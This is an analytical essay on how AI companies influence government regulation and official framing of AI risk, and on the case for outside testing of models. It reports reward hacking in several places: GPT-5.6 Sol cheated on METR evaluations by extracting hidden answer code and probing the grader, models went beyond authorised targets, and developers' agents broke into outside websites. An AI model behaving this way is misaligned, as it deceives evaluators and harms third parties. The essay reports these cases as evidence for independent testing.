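Businesses cited less than every other group except private individuals. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited at about eight times the business rate. According to the preprint's abstract, universities, government bodies and civil society also cited significantly more legal sources than businesses did. The detailed results support this for civil society, which cited them at 2.2 times the business rate, but the differences for universities and government bodies could be due to chance. Trade associations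 also cited significantly more legal sources than businesses.

These findings count against the idea that companies capture AI regulation through comments alone. The agencies in this sample had plenty of documented evidence from other organisations, which they could have used to question what businesses told them. An agency with evidence only from companies might have little choice but to accept their account. Contrary to what Tran and colleagues expected, businesses did not cite their own work unusually often. Thirty-eight of the 779 organisations, of several different kinds, made more than half of all self-citations.

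The study is only a partial test of Wagner's theory. Information capture depends partly on volume, and the study's comparison at equal length removes differences in volume. The study also left out secondary attachments, where a company might put technical reports, and counted trade associations separately from the firms they often represent. Counting citations also misses unpublished data. A developer that describes an internal test of its own model may cite nothing, even though it gives the agency information that no university could supply.

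The study also does not measure whether comments changed the rules. It recorded what commenters cited but not how agencies responded, and many of the dockets had not yet led to a regulation. An agency could have followed a business comment with no sources over a university comment with fifty. Earlier research on influence is mixed. Tran and colleagues cite work by Susan Webb Yackee and others finding that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. They also cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may mention a comment mainly to show a court that they considered it.

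### Private briefings and company data

Officials often hear from companies before a draft exists for anyone to comment on. The Oxford Political Review opinion essay *Private Sector Firms Are Telling the Stories* gives several examples. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, demonstrated ChatGPT live at a US Capitol session that its congressional hosts described as educational. At a later Senate hearing, Senator John Kennedy invited him to "tell us what rules to implement". That September, 13 of the 22 reported attendees at a closed Senate forum on AI regulation were technology chief executives. A White House meeting on AI infrastructure a year later included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and Nvidia, but nobody from universities or civil society.

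The essay argues that such invitations lead governments to treat company heads as impartial experts. Guest lists are reasonable evidence of who had the chance to shape officials' first ideas, but they don't show what anyone said or whether it affected a later text. For example, Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful AI models at the Senate hearing, and Congress had not created one three years later.

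Companies also supply facts that officials cannot easily get elsewhere. A figure from a company's report may appear in a briefing note, then in a speech, then in a strategy document, and lose its caveats along the way. By choosing what to measure, a company can affect which problem officials think they have, even if it invents or exaggerates nothing. For instance, when a developer publishes data on how its customers use AI at work, a government can write more easily about productivity than about surveillance, on which it may have no comparable figures. According to the essay, decades of outsourcing have also left governments with fewer technical staff who could question such data. Universities might provide this expertise, though some depend on AI companies for money and computing power.

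### Movement of staff

People also move between companies and government, and bring their views and contacts with them. Michael Kratsios was a managing director at Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, before he became head of the White House science office. David Sacks was a technology investor before he became the White House's AI adviser. Both signed the introduction to the US AI Action Plan of July 2025. Jade Leung worked on governance at OpenAI before joining the British government's testing institute, and in 2025 she became the prime minister's AI adviser.

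People also move from government to AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who as prime minister hosted the heads of AI companies at the 2023 Bletchley summit, took advisory roles with Microsoft and Anthropic in October 2025, on condition that he did not lobby the government for them. George Osborne, a former chancellor, joined OpenAI two months later.

A former AI company employee who drafts policy might adopt the company's assumptions without being lobbied. An official who hopes for a job in the industry has a reason not to annoy potential employers. But hiring from the industry also gives governments people who understand the technology, and a person's background doesn't determine what they write. An industry background may even count against an official, as it apparently did when the White House removed a former Anthropic researcher from the leadership of its testing centre in April 2026. Some former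 officials join the industry's critics. Amba Kak, who advised the Federal Trade Commission on AI, is now co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, where she has criticised the companies' lobbying.

### The US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration requested public comments on a planned AI strategy in February 2025 and published America's AI Action Plan that July. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic submitted comments. The table compares four of their requests with the plan.

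| Request | Made by | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override state laws on AI | OpenAI, Google | Steers federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but leaves their laws in force | Partly adopted |
| Exempt data-centre projects from some environmental reviews | OpenAI | New exemptions for certain data-centre work | Adopted |
| Build government capacity to test powerful models for national security risks | Anthropic | Testing led by the Commerce Department's centre, and support for the science of evaluation | Adopted |
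| Relax the Biden administration's limits on chip exports | OpenAI, Google | Stronger enforcement of export controls | Absent |

Dinesh, who made a similar comparison across seven companies, concludes that the matches "should not be attributed to coincidence". He reasons that agencies must factor industry arguments into the result because they have a legal duty to consider comments. But that duty applies to binding rules, and the Action Plan was a strategy document. Even under that duty, an agency can consider a comment and reject it. Dinesh also treats the funding condition as equivalent to overriding state laws. But a state willing to lose some federal money can keep its law, and the plan says that the federal government should not interfere with prudent state laws.

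Other companies had made most of the same requests. Amazon also wanted federal law to override a "patchwork" of state rules, and Microsoft complained that differing rules diverted resources from innovation to compliance. All six large developers and cloud companies in Dinesh's comparison wanted faster permits for data centres or their energy supply. Amazon, like Anthropic, asked for federal support for the science of evaluating models. The industry as a whole might therefore have influenced the plan, but nobody can credit the result to OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

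The administration also had its own reasons for the policies in the plan. On his first day in office, before the administration had requested any comments, President Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for energy projects. Three days later he ordered them to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. Officials with these instructions might well have written much of the plan without industry's help. The companies also knew about the orders and could have chosen requests that the government was already likely to grant.

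A simple count of matches can mislead, as the export request shows. The Commerce Department had already announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule that OpenAI and Google disliked, so by July there was little left to request. The request's absence from the plan may not mean, as Dinesh concludes, that national security overrode the industry's wishes. Anthropic had asked for stronger export controls, so the plan's promise of tighter enforcement suited one developer and not others.

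A match between a company's request and the plan is more persuasive evidence of influence when it is very specific. According to Dinesh, Meta asked for a nationwide permit for data centres under the Clean Water Act, and the plan said the government would explore one. Two people are less likely to think of that independently than of "less red tape". Still, a trade association or an official may have suggested the permit first and Meta repeated it. Dinesh makes a similar argument about the plan's support for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, because Meta was the only one of the seven companies to ask for it. But organisations outside his comparison also wanted it, including Hugging Face, which hosts such models.

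Better evidence of causation would come from inside the government. Comparing drafts from before and after the comments arrived would show which passages had changed. Emails or meeting notes might show that an official copied a company's wording or was persuaded by its argument. Researchers could also list every request in a random sample of submissions before reading the plan, then check whether it adopted a larger share of requests from companies than from universities and civil society. Even if it did, companies might have asked for things the administration already wanted. The strongest evidence would be cases in which officials had opposed an idea, heard from a company and then adopted it.

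### Britain's agreements with three developers

In 2025 the British government signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company had a say in the wording of its memorandum because it was a party to it. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, and many of the commitments in them are to explore possibilities.

The agreement with Anthropic, announced on 14 February, covers the use of AI in public services and cooperation on security research. It also includes work with the Anthropic Economic Index, the company's data on how people use its Claude models. Through this work, company data could enter official thinking about jobs and skills. The data may be useful, but Claude users are not a representative sample of British workers.

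OpenAI's agreement followed on 21 July. The company would look at investing in British data centres and expanding its London office, and the two sides would explore uses of AI in areas such as justice, defence and education. OpenAI also agreed to share technical information with UK AISI. In December, Google DeepMind promised British scientists priority access to some of its research tools, said it would open an automated materials laboratory in 2026, and agreed to work more closely with UK AISI.

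Ministers presented the agreements mainly as a source of economic growth, scientific progress and better public services. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said of the OpenAI agreement that Britain could not become a leading country in AI without companies like OpenAI. The publicity also quoted Altman and the heads of the other two developers. Such announcements are a poor guide to how the government would judge a developer's safety claims, because both sides want to present a new partnership as a success.

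The agreements could nonetheless affect that judgement. The department that runs the institute testing these companies' models also hopes the companies will bring investment and cheaper public services. A minister who has just praised a developer as essential to the country may find it awkward to publish a warning about its latest model. But the agreements also help the institute obtain information it has no legal power to demand. The government published the memoranda, which show what each side promised, but not the earlier drafts or the requests that officials refused.

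## How official statements describe AI risk

Framing is the choice of which risks, causes and remedies to mention. Presidents Biden and Trump framed AI very differently in the opening lines of their executive orders. Biden began his 2023 order, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI, by warning that irresponsible use could worsen fraud, discrimination, bias and disinformation, harm workers, stifle competition and threaten national security. Trump began his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, by crediting America's lead partly to its refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The only danger he mentioned in those lines was "new national security considerations".

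The way a government frames AI risk affects which problems it studies and what it accepts as a solution, even when a narrow focus is natural, as in an order about security. An official who thinks of AI mainly as a possible weapon will want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon, while one who worries more about unfair decisions will want to know how it treats different applicants for the same job.

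The names of the two governments' testing institutes, and the announcements that came with them, are a good place to watch framing change.

| Change of name | Risks named | Risks ruled out or not mentioned | Earlier language it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute (Britain, February 2025) | Chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud, child sexual abuse; loss of human control in the minister's speech only | Bias and freedom of speech, both ruled out | Developers' safety documents; defence officials |
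| AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US, June 2025) | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, hidden flaws in foreign AI | Bias, loss of human control | Companies' complaints about burdensome rules; Trump's first orders on AI |
| "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence" (US, September 2026) | None in the order's statement of purpose; the testing centre kept its 2025 list | All, in the statement of purpose | Researchers' word for a hypothetical AI far more capable than people |

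### From safety to security in Britain

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not mention the danger of people losing control of AI systems. But in his speech, published as *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic and that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how it could happen. He also rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists".

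The new name may have changed the institute's image more than its work. Kyle said in the press release that the work would not change, and ten days later he told Parliament that the name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). The institute did gain a new criminal misuse team. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interprets "safety" as broader than "security", covering chatbot misinformation and AI's effects on society. If Kyle was right, such subjects had never been central to the institute, and the announcement made that explicit.

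The list of risks resembles the one in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety thresholds. In the same press release, the government also announced its agreement with Anthropic and quoted the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who used the institute's new name. Anthropic therefore probably knew about the change in advance, but nothing published shows that the company asked for it.

Other explanations are plausible. Weapons and cyberattacks are ordinary subjects at a security conference, and ministers may also have wanted to sound closer to Washington. Days earlier, at the AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" (Oduro, 2025, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*).

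### From safety to innovation in the United States

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, renamed the American institute on 3 June 2025. In his department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed under the guise of national security and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". That description did not fit the institute well, because it tested models under voluntary agreements.

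The department told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Testers can demonstrate that a model finds flaws in software, but it is much harder to demonstrate that a future system would escape human control, so this focus is likely to delay work on that danger. It doesn't explain why the department left out bias, which researchers can measure in systems already in use. The department also told the centre to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, a job one would expect a trade office to do rather than a testing laboratory.

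That phrase resembles both Trump's January 2025 order on American leadership in AI and companies' complaints about state rules in their comments on the AI Action Plan.

Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a shift from public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, wrote that the institute's core mission continued under a new name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* also described the institute's main role as more or less the same.

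Officials' remarks were not a reliable guide either. In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a technology trade association that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST to run evaluations of existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he wanted the agency to write standards, after which industry could do "all the evals that they ever imagined". Yet the Action Plan, which he had helped introduce the day before, gave NIST's centre more evaluations to do.

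Even when Biden was president, the word "safety" did not guarantee attention to bias. Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, attended a NIST workshop in November 2023 at which the agency proposed a working group on society and technology. It later became a group on safety and security. In May 2026 NIST removed "safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that one of the six new task groups would study the bias and limitations of generative AI.

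### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their websites and in their reports and letters. He justified the change by citing the technology's "limitless opportunities" for Americans, according to the text printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. The newspaper describes the change as an attempt to improve public opinion amid anger about electricity prices and jobs. It cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter limits on AI and 73% opposed a data centre in their community.

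Researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human abilities, as TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* explains. The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, applies the new term to everything that federal law already calls artificial intelligence. An existing system can therefore receive the new label "without demonstrating any additional capabilities", according to *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*, a Space.com report on how NASA has applied the order.

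This makes official warnings harder to interpret. A statement about "the risks of super intelligence" could now be about a customer-service chatbot or a system that nobody has built. When NIST asked for comments in November on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it used "SI" to mean ordinary AI systems, but a reader who didn't know about the order might think it meant hypothetical ones.

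The order did not change the testing centre's stated priorities. NIST's page for the centre repeats the 2025 task list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". In this case the industry also seems to have followed the government. When asked whether SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI, Elon Musk said it would.

### Do companies want risks played down?

Critics of the AI industry disagree about how it influences official statements on AI risk. Some think companies persuade officials to play down the risks. Others think companies exaggerate extreme future risks, and that this distracts from present harms and favours large firms.

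Plenty of official statements fit the charge of playing down AI risk. In the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the administration boasted of eliminating Biden's "overreaching and harmful AI policies". The complaint that regulation stifles innovation was also the most common argument in the news articles that Birhane and colleagues studied. A September 2026 Associated Press report, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, gives blunter examples. Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Trump he agreed there had been too much alarmism.

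KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes investors and company founders in San Francisco as delighted with this position, but that doesn't show that they caused it. Sacks, a former technology investor, may have brought the industry's views into government, or Trump may have chosen him because the two already agreed.

### Do companies want risks played up?

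Anthropic and OpenAI gave the opposite message that September. Their chief executives said that America's most advanced models were so powerful that they were dangerous, and called for regulation and independent tests before release. The critics whom the Los Angeles Times article quotes object for different reasons:

- Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that existential risk was again taking attention from present dangers, and gave the example of military AI systems that already kill people.
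- Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data company PitchBook, said that the companies were courting investors before selling shares to the public, and using safety to build a "moat" against smaller rivals.
- Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US testing centre, said that the companies were not asking for more oversight from that centre, but planned to write their own audit terms and choose their own evaluators.
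- Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that the talk redirected public pressure instead of using it to do something good.

These criticisms don't all support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo believes the extreme risks are real and worries that the companies will do too little about them, so his objection is no reason to ignore the warnings. Rolfes gives a plausible motive but, in the article at least, no example of a smaller firm that lost business because of safety concerns. Stosz makes a more specific claim, which readers can compare with the companies' proposals. He also has his own interest, because he now works for Transluce, which tests models for developers.

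Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years before its planned share sale. OpenAI pointed out that it had recently paused training its most advanced models. A pause is better evidence of concern than a speech because it sets a developer back relative to its rivals, though OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also listed "existential risk to humanity" in its share prospectus. This is hard to interpret because companies include unlikely dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

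An earlier dispute concerned the EU's AI Act. *AI Safety* (2024), a paper critical of the AI safety movement, argues that "safety" in the first draft of April 2021 mostly referred to people's safety and appeared beside health and fundamental rights. It argues that by the December 2023 negotiations, the emphasis had moved towards the safety of the AI itself, and hidden harms to people had become a lower priority. The change in wording is suggestive, but ChatGPT was also released in that period and gave legislators new systems to consider. The final Act still regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing.

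The two accounts could both be true of different companies. Investors in small start-ups may want risks played down, while a large developer may be happy to talk about catastrophe. Both accounts predict that official messages will neglect present harms such as bias and surveillance, so a statement that omits those harms isn't evidence for one account over the other. The accounts differ on how officials will respond to warnings of catastrophe. In autumn 2026 the American president and his adviser publicly ridiculed such warnings, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic and OpenAI control the government's language. Companies might still get the policy they want from a government that rejects their warnings, if it lets them choose the remedy.

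### Safety work as an argument against rules

Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that technologies that companies present as protecting the public can also serve to influence the law.

Some training methods may help a company avoid existing rules. For example, a company might train a model on data that stays on users' own devices, or on artificial records that imitate real ones. It can then argue that it no longer handles personal data in the way privacy law was written to regulate.

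Other safety work may change the rules that governments consider. Yew and Judge put evaluations, the open release of models, and alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends) in this group. If a legislature proposed requiring a public body to test models before release, developers could reply that they already run such tests, that the science is moving too fast for a statute, and that an industry standard would be easier to update. Each point might be correct, but if legislators accepted the standard instead of the law, developers would decide what counts as a pass and could change it later.

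The argument applies even when the safety work is real, because an evaluation can find a real danger and also help a company resist regulation. Legislators sometimes write a law around a voluntary standard that companies have already tried out, so such standards do not always replace laws. Yew and Judge's concern is weaker when a company presents its tests as a way to meet a legal duty than when it presents them as a reason to have no duty.

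Officials can make the same argument without prompting. Kratsios suggested that NIST write the standards and industry run the evaluations, which would leave developers in charge of testing. He did so while complaining that government had taken existential risk too seriously.

### Five questions about an official message

A reader can judge a government's statement about AI risk without knowing who influenced it.

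1. **Does it cite a test?** Kyle did so in Munich, when he said that people could get round the safeguards of every model the institute had tested.
2. **Who ran the test?** In Kyle's example it was a public body. A minister who repeats a figure from a system card is passing on the developer's own result.
3. **Can outsiders check it?** Kyle named no models and gave no scores in his speech, so listeners would have needed a published report.
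4. **Which risks are missing?** A comparison with an earlier statement, or with a list from an organisation that has different interests, can help to find them.
5. **Who gains if people believe it?** A gain is a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't make the statement false.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on 29 September 2026, does badly on the first three questions. It is a one-page voluntary agreement. One of its principles is that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes much of the accord. The signatories promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. They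 cite no test showing that such controls work. That is understandable in a set of promises, but Trump also made a factual claim. Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* reports that he told reporters he was seeing "tremendous self-policing". He offered no evidence, and in the preceding months developers' own AI agents had broken into outside websites.

The public would also struggle to check whether a company had kept its promises. The auditors and internal teams report to the company's board, and none of the four promises requires their findings to be published. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

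The risks the statement names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack systems in ways nobody intended. It adds the unintended hacking, which had already happened, to the examples the testing centre gave in 2025. It leaves out jobs, surveillance, military use and the effects of data centres, though the effects of data centres were among the main causes of public anger. One page can't cover everything, but the signatories would also be less comfortable making promises on these subjects.

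The companies gain if people believe the accord is enough, because they can reassure customers without accepting a legal duty. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said the accord should give people more confidence in the technology. The president can respond to public concern without regulating. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The public could also gain if the companies find and fix problems they would otherwise miss.

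In the accord, the government endorses safety work that the companies control, which is close to what Yew and Judge describe. The accord also resembles OpenAI's position, reported two days earlier, that developers needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate. But the signatories acknowledged that turning the steps into law might make sense later, and within days Trump created a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to recommend a federal response. Its work includes reviewing how companies report breaches and hacks. The accord is therefore good evidence of what the six companies and the president were willing to promise in September 2026, but not of how safe the companies' models are.

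## The argument for testing by outsiders

AI developers have good reasons to test their own models, and they employ many of the people who know how to do it. The argument that outsiders should test the models too has five premises:

1. Officials and the public act on developers' safety claims.
2. Developers gain from favourable results and control what they release.
3. A stake of this kind can change what a company reports.
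4. Outsiders can find things that developers miss or leave out.
5. The benefits of outside testing exceed its costs.

Someone could accept the first four premises and still oppose outside testing because it costs too much or causes harm of its own. The evidence is also much better for some premises than for others.

### Acting on a developer's word

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of several large banks. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that they wanted the banks to know about the risks from Mythos and similar models, and to take precautions. That account relies on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026)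 reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting in a television interview.

The warning originated in Anthropic's internal tests. The company had privately briefed senior federal officials beforehand, according to *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an essay on the regulation blog Notice & Comment. The meeting produced no written record or public statement, so the banks could not verify the grounds for the warning. British ministers, who wrote to businesses eight days later, could at least cite an evaluation by UK AISI.

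Some security specialists thought that governments had overreacted. In Reuters' *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who heads the software security firm Semgrep, called the model a real advance but said the response wasn't supported by what people knew about its practical effects. A researcher with early access to Mythos told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle. The harder job was to work out which ones mattered and fix them without breaking anything. Later models have gone much further, and by December GPT-6.2 Astra was breaking into UK AISI's hardest simulated network on every attempt. But in April the banks had to rely heavily on one company's account of its own model when they decided how much to spend on defence. If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, the banks'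 security staff would have wasted time, and if it had understated the danger, the banks would have been more exposed.

Officials need outside tests even though they don't believe everything developers tell them. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax, and Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, describes distrust of AI companies as the main barrier to overseeing them. But an official who distrusts a developer's warning still has to find out whether it is true, and has few other sources of information.

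### What developers gain and what they control

The financial stakes are very large. In September 2026 Olson reported that Anthropic would probably seek to raise $100 billion in a share sale that valued it at $2 trillion.

It is less clear which results favour a developer. A developer wants customers to think its model is capable and regulators to think it is safe. Sometimes an alarming result also helps the developer. Reuters observes that the response to Mythos increased Anthropic's stature along with the perceived threat. Readers therefore can't correct for commercial interest by assuming that developers always play down risks.

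Developers also decide who may test a model before its release. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report, which it could not confirm, that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first letting UK AISI test it. The FT described this as the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. Comparable American organisations got access. Anthropic gave no public explanation. It may have had a good reason, but the institute could do nothing about the decision.

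Outsiders can't check some results even after a model is released. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula found that some headline results for the two models, released in June, depended on Anthropic's internal testing software, its own scoring methods, very large amounts of computing power or settings that ordinary customers can't use. Simula found similar practices across the industry, and judged that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI or Google about how it compared models and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

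Claims about behaviour seem harder to check than claims about ability. OpenAI's September announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives many ability scores on tests that other organisations wrote, but four of the six rows in its alignment table are labelled "internal". OpenAI also tested whether a model facing a very hard or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. This may be a real and important improvement, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it and reported the score.

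### Evidence from drug research

A motive to distort results doesn't prove that anyone distorts them. The best evidence that the motive affects results comes from medicine, where companies have paid for studies of their own products for decades, and researchers can compare these with studies of similar products paid for by other funders.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by the international medical evidence organisation Cochrane, compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It pooled findings from 75 papers that had each made this comparison. The main results are risk ratios, where 1 means that both groups reached a given result equally often and 1.27 means that company-sponsored studies reached it 27% more often.

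| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Cochrane's grade for the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on benefits favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

The first figure means that if 50 of every 100 studies without company sponsorship favoured a drug, about 64 of every 100 company-sponsored studies would.

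The company-sponsored studies did about as well as the others at assigning patients to groups at random and following them up, and better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Cochrane concluded that standard quality checklists do not capture whatever causes the difference. The conclusions of company-sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often than those of other studies did (risk ratio 0.83), so some of the bias may enter when people write the conclusions.

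In *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, which is a stronger claim than the grades in the table justify. Companies may also prefer to pay for trials of drugs that already look promising, which would produce some gap even if everyone reported honestly. But the pattern has persisted. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded partly by industry.

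### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Bero and her colleagues write that a sponsor can influence a study through the framing of the question, the study's design, conduct and analysis, the choice of which results to report, and the spin in the conclusions. An AI developer can use all of these in a system card while still running each test competently, just as the drug companies' trials passed the standard checks.

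However, the Cochrane review's evidence is weakest on harms, the part closest to AI safety. Only four papers covered harms, and their confidence interval includes both a large bias in favour of sponsors and a moderate one against them. The firmer finding, on benefits, is more relevant to a developer's claim that its model is good at mathematics than to a claim that the model won't help make a weapon.

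Drug companies have to run their trials under a regulator's rules, while an AI developer in the United States can mostly choose its own tests, which leaves more room for bias. But outsiders can rerun many AI tests within days once they have the model, whereas a drug trial can take years to repeat. A developer that published a false score on a well-known test would risk being caught quickly.

Developers also publish unfavorable results about their own systems. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra reports that Astra scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic exam, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. It also states that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

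The medical evidence makes it reasonable to suspect bias in developers' safety claims, but it doesn't justify applying the 27% figure to system cards. An AI equivalent of the Cochrane review would need many pairs of results for the same model on the same test, with one result in each pair from the developer and one from an outsider. Until someone collects them, we have to rely on individual cases.

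### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra "saturates" the test with a score of 99.9%, and printed this beside GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8%.

ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on another, the Provider Adapter. The setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features designed by OpenAI that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the record of a long game.

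Both scores are genuine, and ARC Prize's testing confirmed OpenAI's figure. But Sol's 7.8% came from the standard setup, so OpenAI's table compared results from two different setups. On the standard setup alone, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra, but not that Sol's score came without those changes. The comparison then spread widely. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage repeated it without the caveat.

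Here the outsider supplied a fairer comparison that the developer had left out, though it did not expose a false claim. It added that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals that much of the real world lacks.

One objection to outside testing is that developers know their systems best, and the same test also provides good evidence for it. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official setup had made GPT-5.6 Sol look much less able than it was. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

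OpenAI had a point, and ARC Prize now reports results from both setups. It keeps the standard setup because that one treats every company's model alike. The higher score is more useful for some questions, such as what a determined attacker could do with a model, which testers should answer using the best available tools. A tester who used only the standard setup would have understated Astra's ability by 37 percentage points. Outside testers therefore need developers' advice on how to run a model. But OpenAI, despite its expertise, published an uneven comparison in its own favour, so developers should help with the testing rather than do all of it.

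### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it hid code in early submissions to find out how METR would mark the final one.

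METR's result depended almost entirely on what it did with these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Each method is defensible. Cheating does not show that a model can do the task, but it does show that the model can get around the rules, which may be the more worrying ability. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. A developer that reported only one of them could have made the model look either unremarkable or far ahead of its rivals without stating anything false, and readers could not have known how much the result depended on that choice.

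METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for a model's ability to improve AI systems. It based this judgement partly on the general trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the judgement was not a fully independent check on the company.

#### Trade secrets

Outside testing can expose a developer's secrets, and OpenAI dealt with that risk through a contract. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR thinks it is reasonable for developers to check reports for confidential material. It says that the review changed none of its conclusions and that it could freely publish anything based only on public information.

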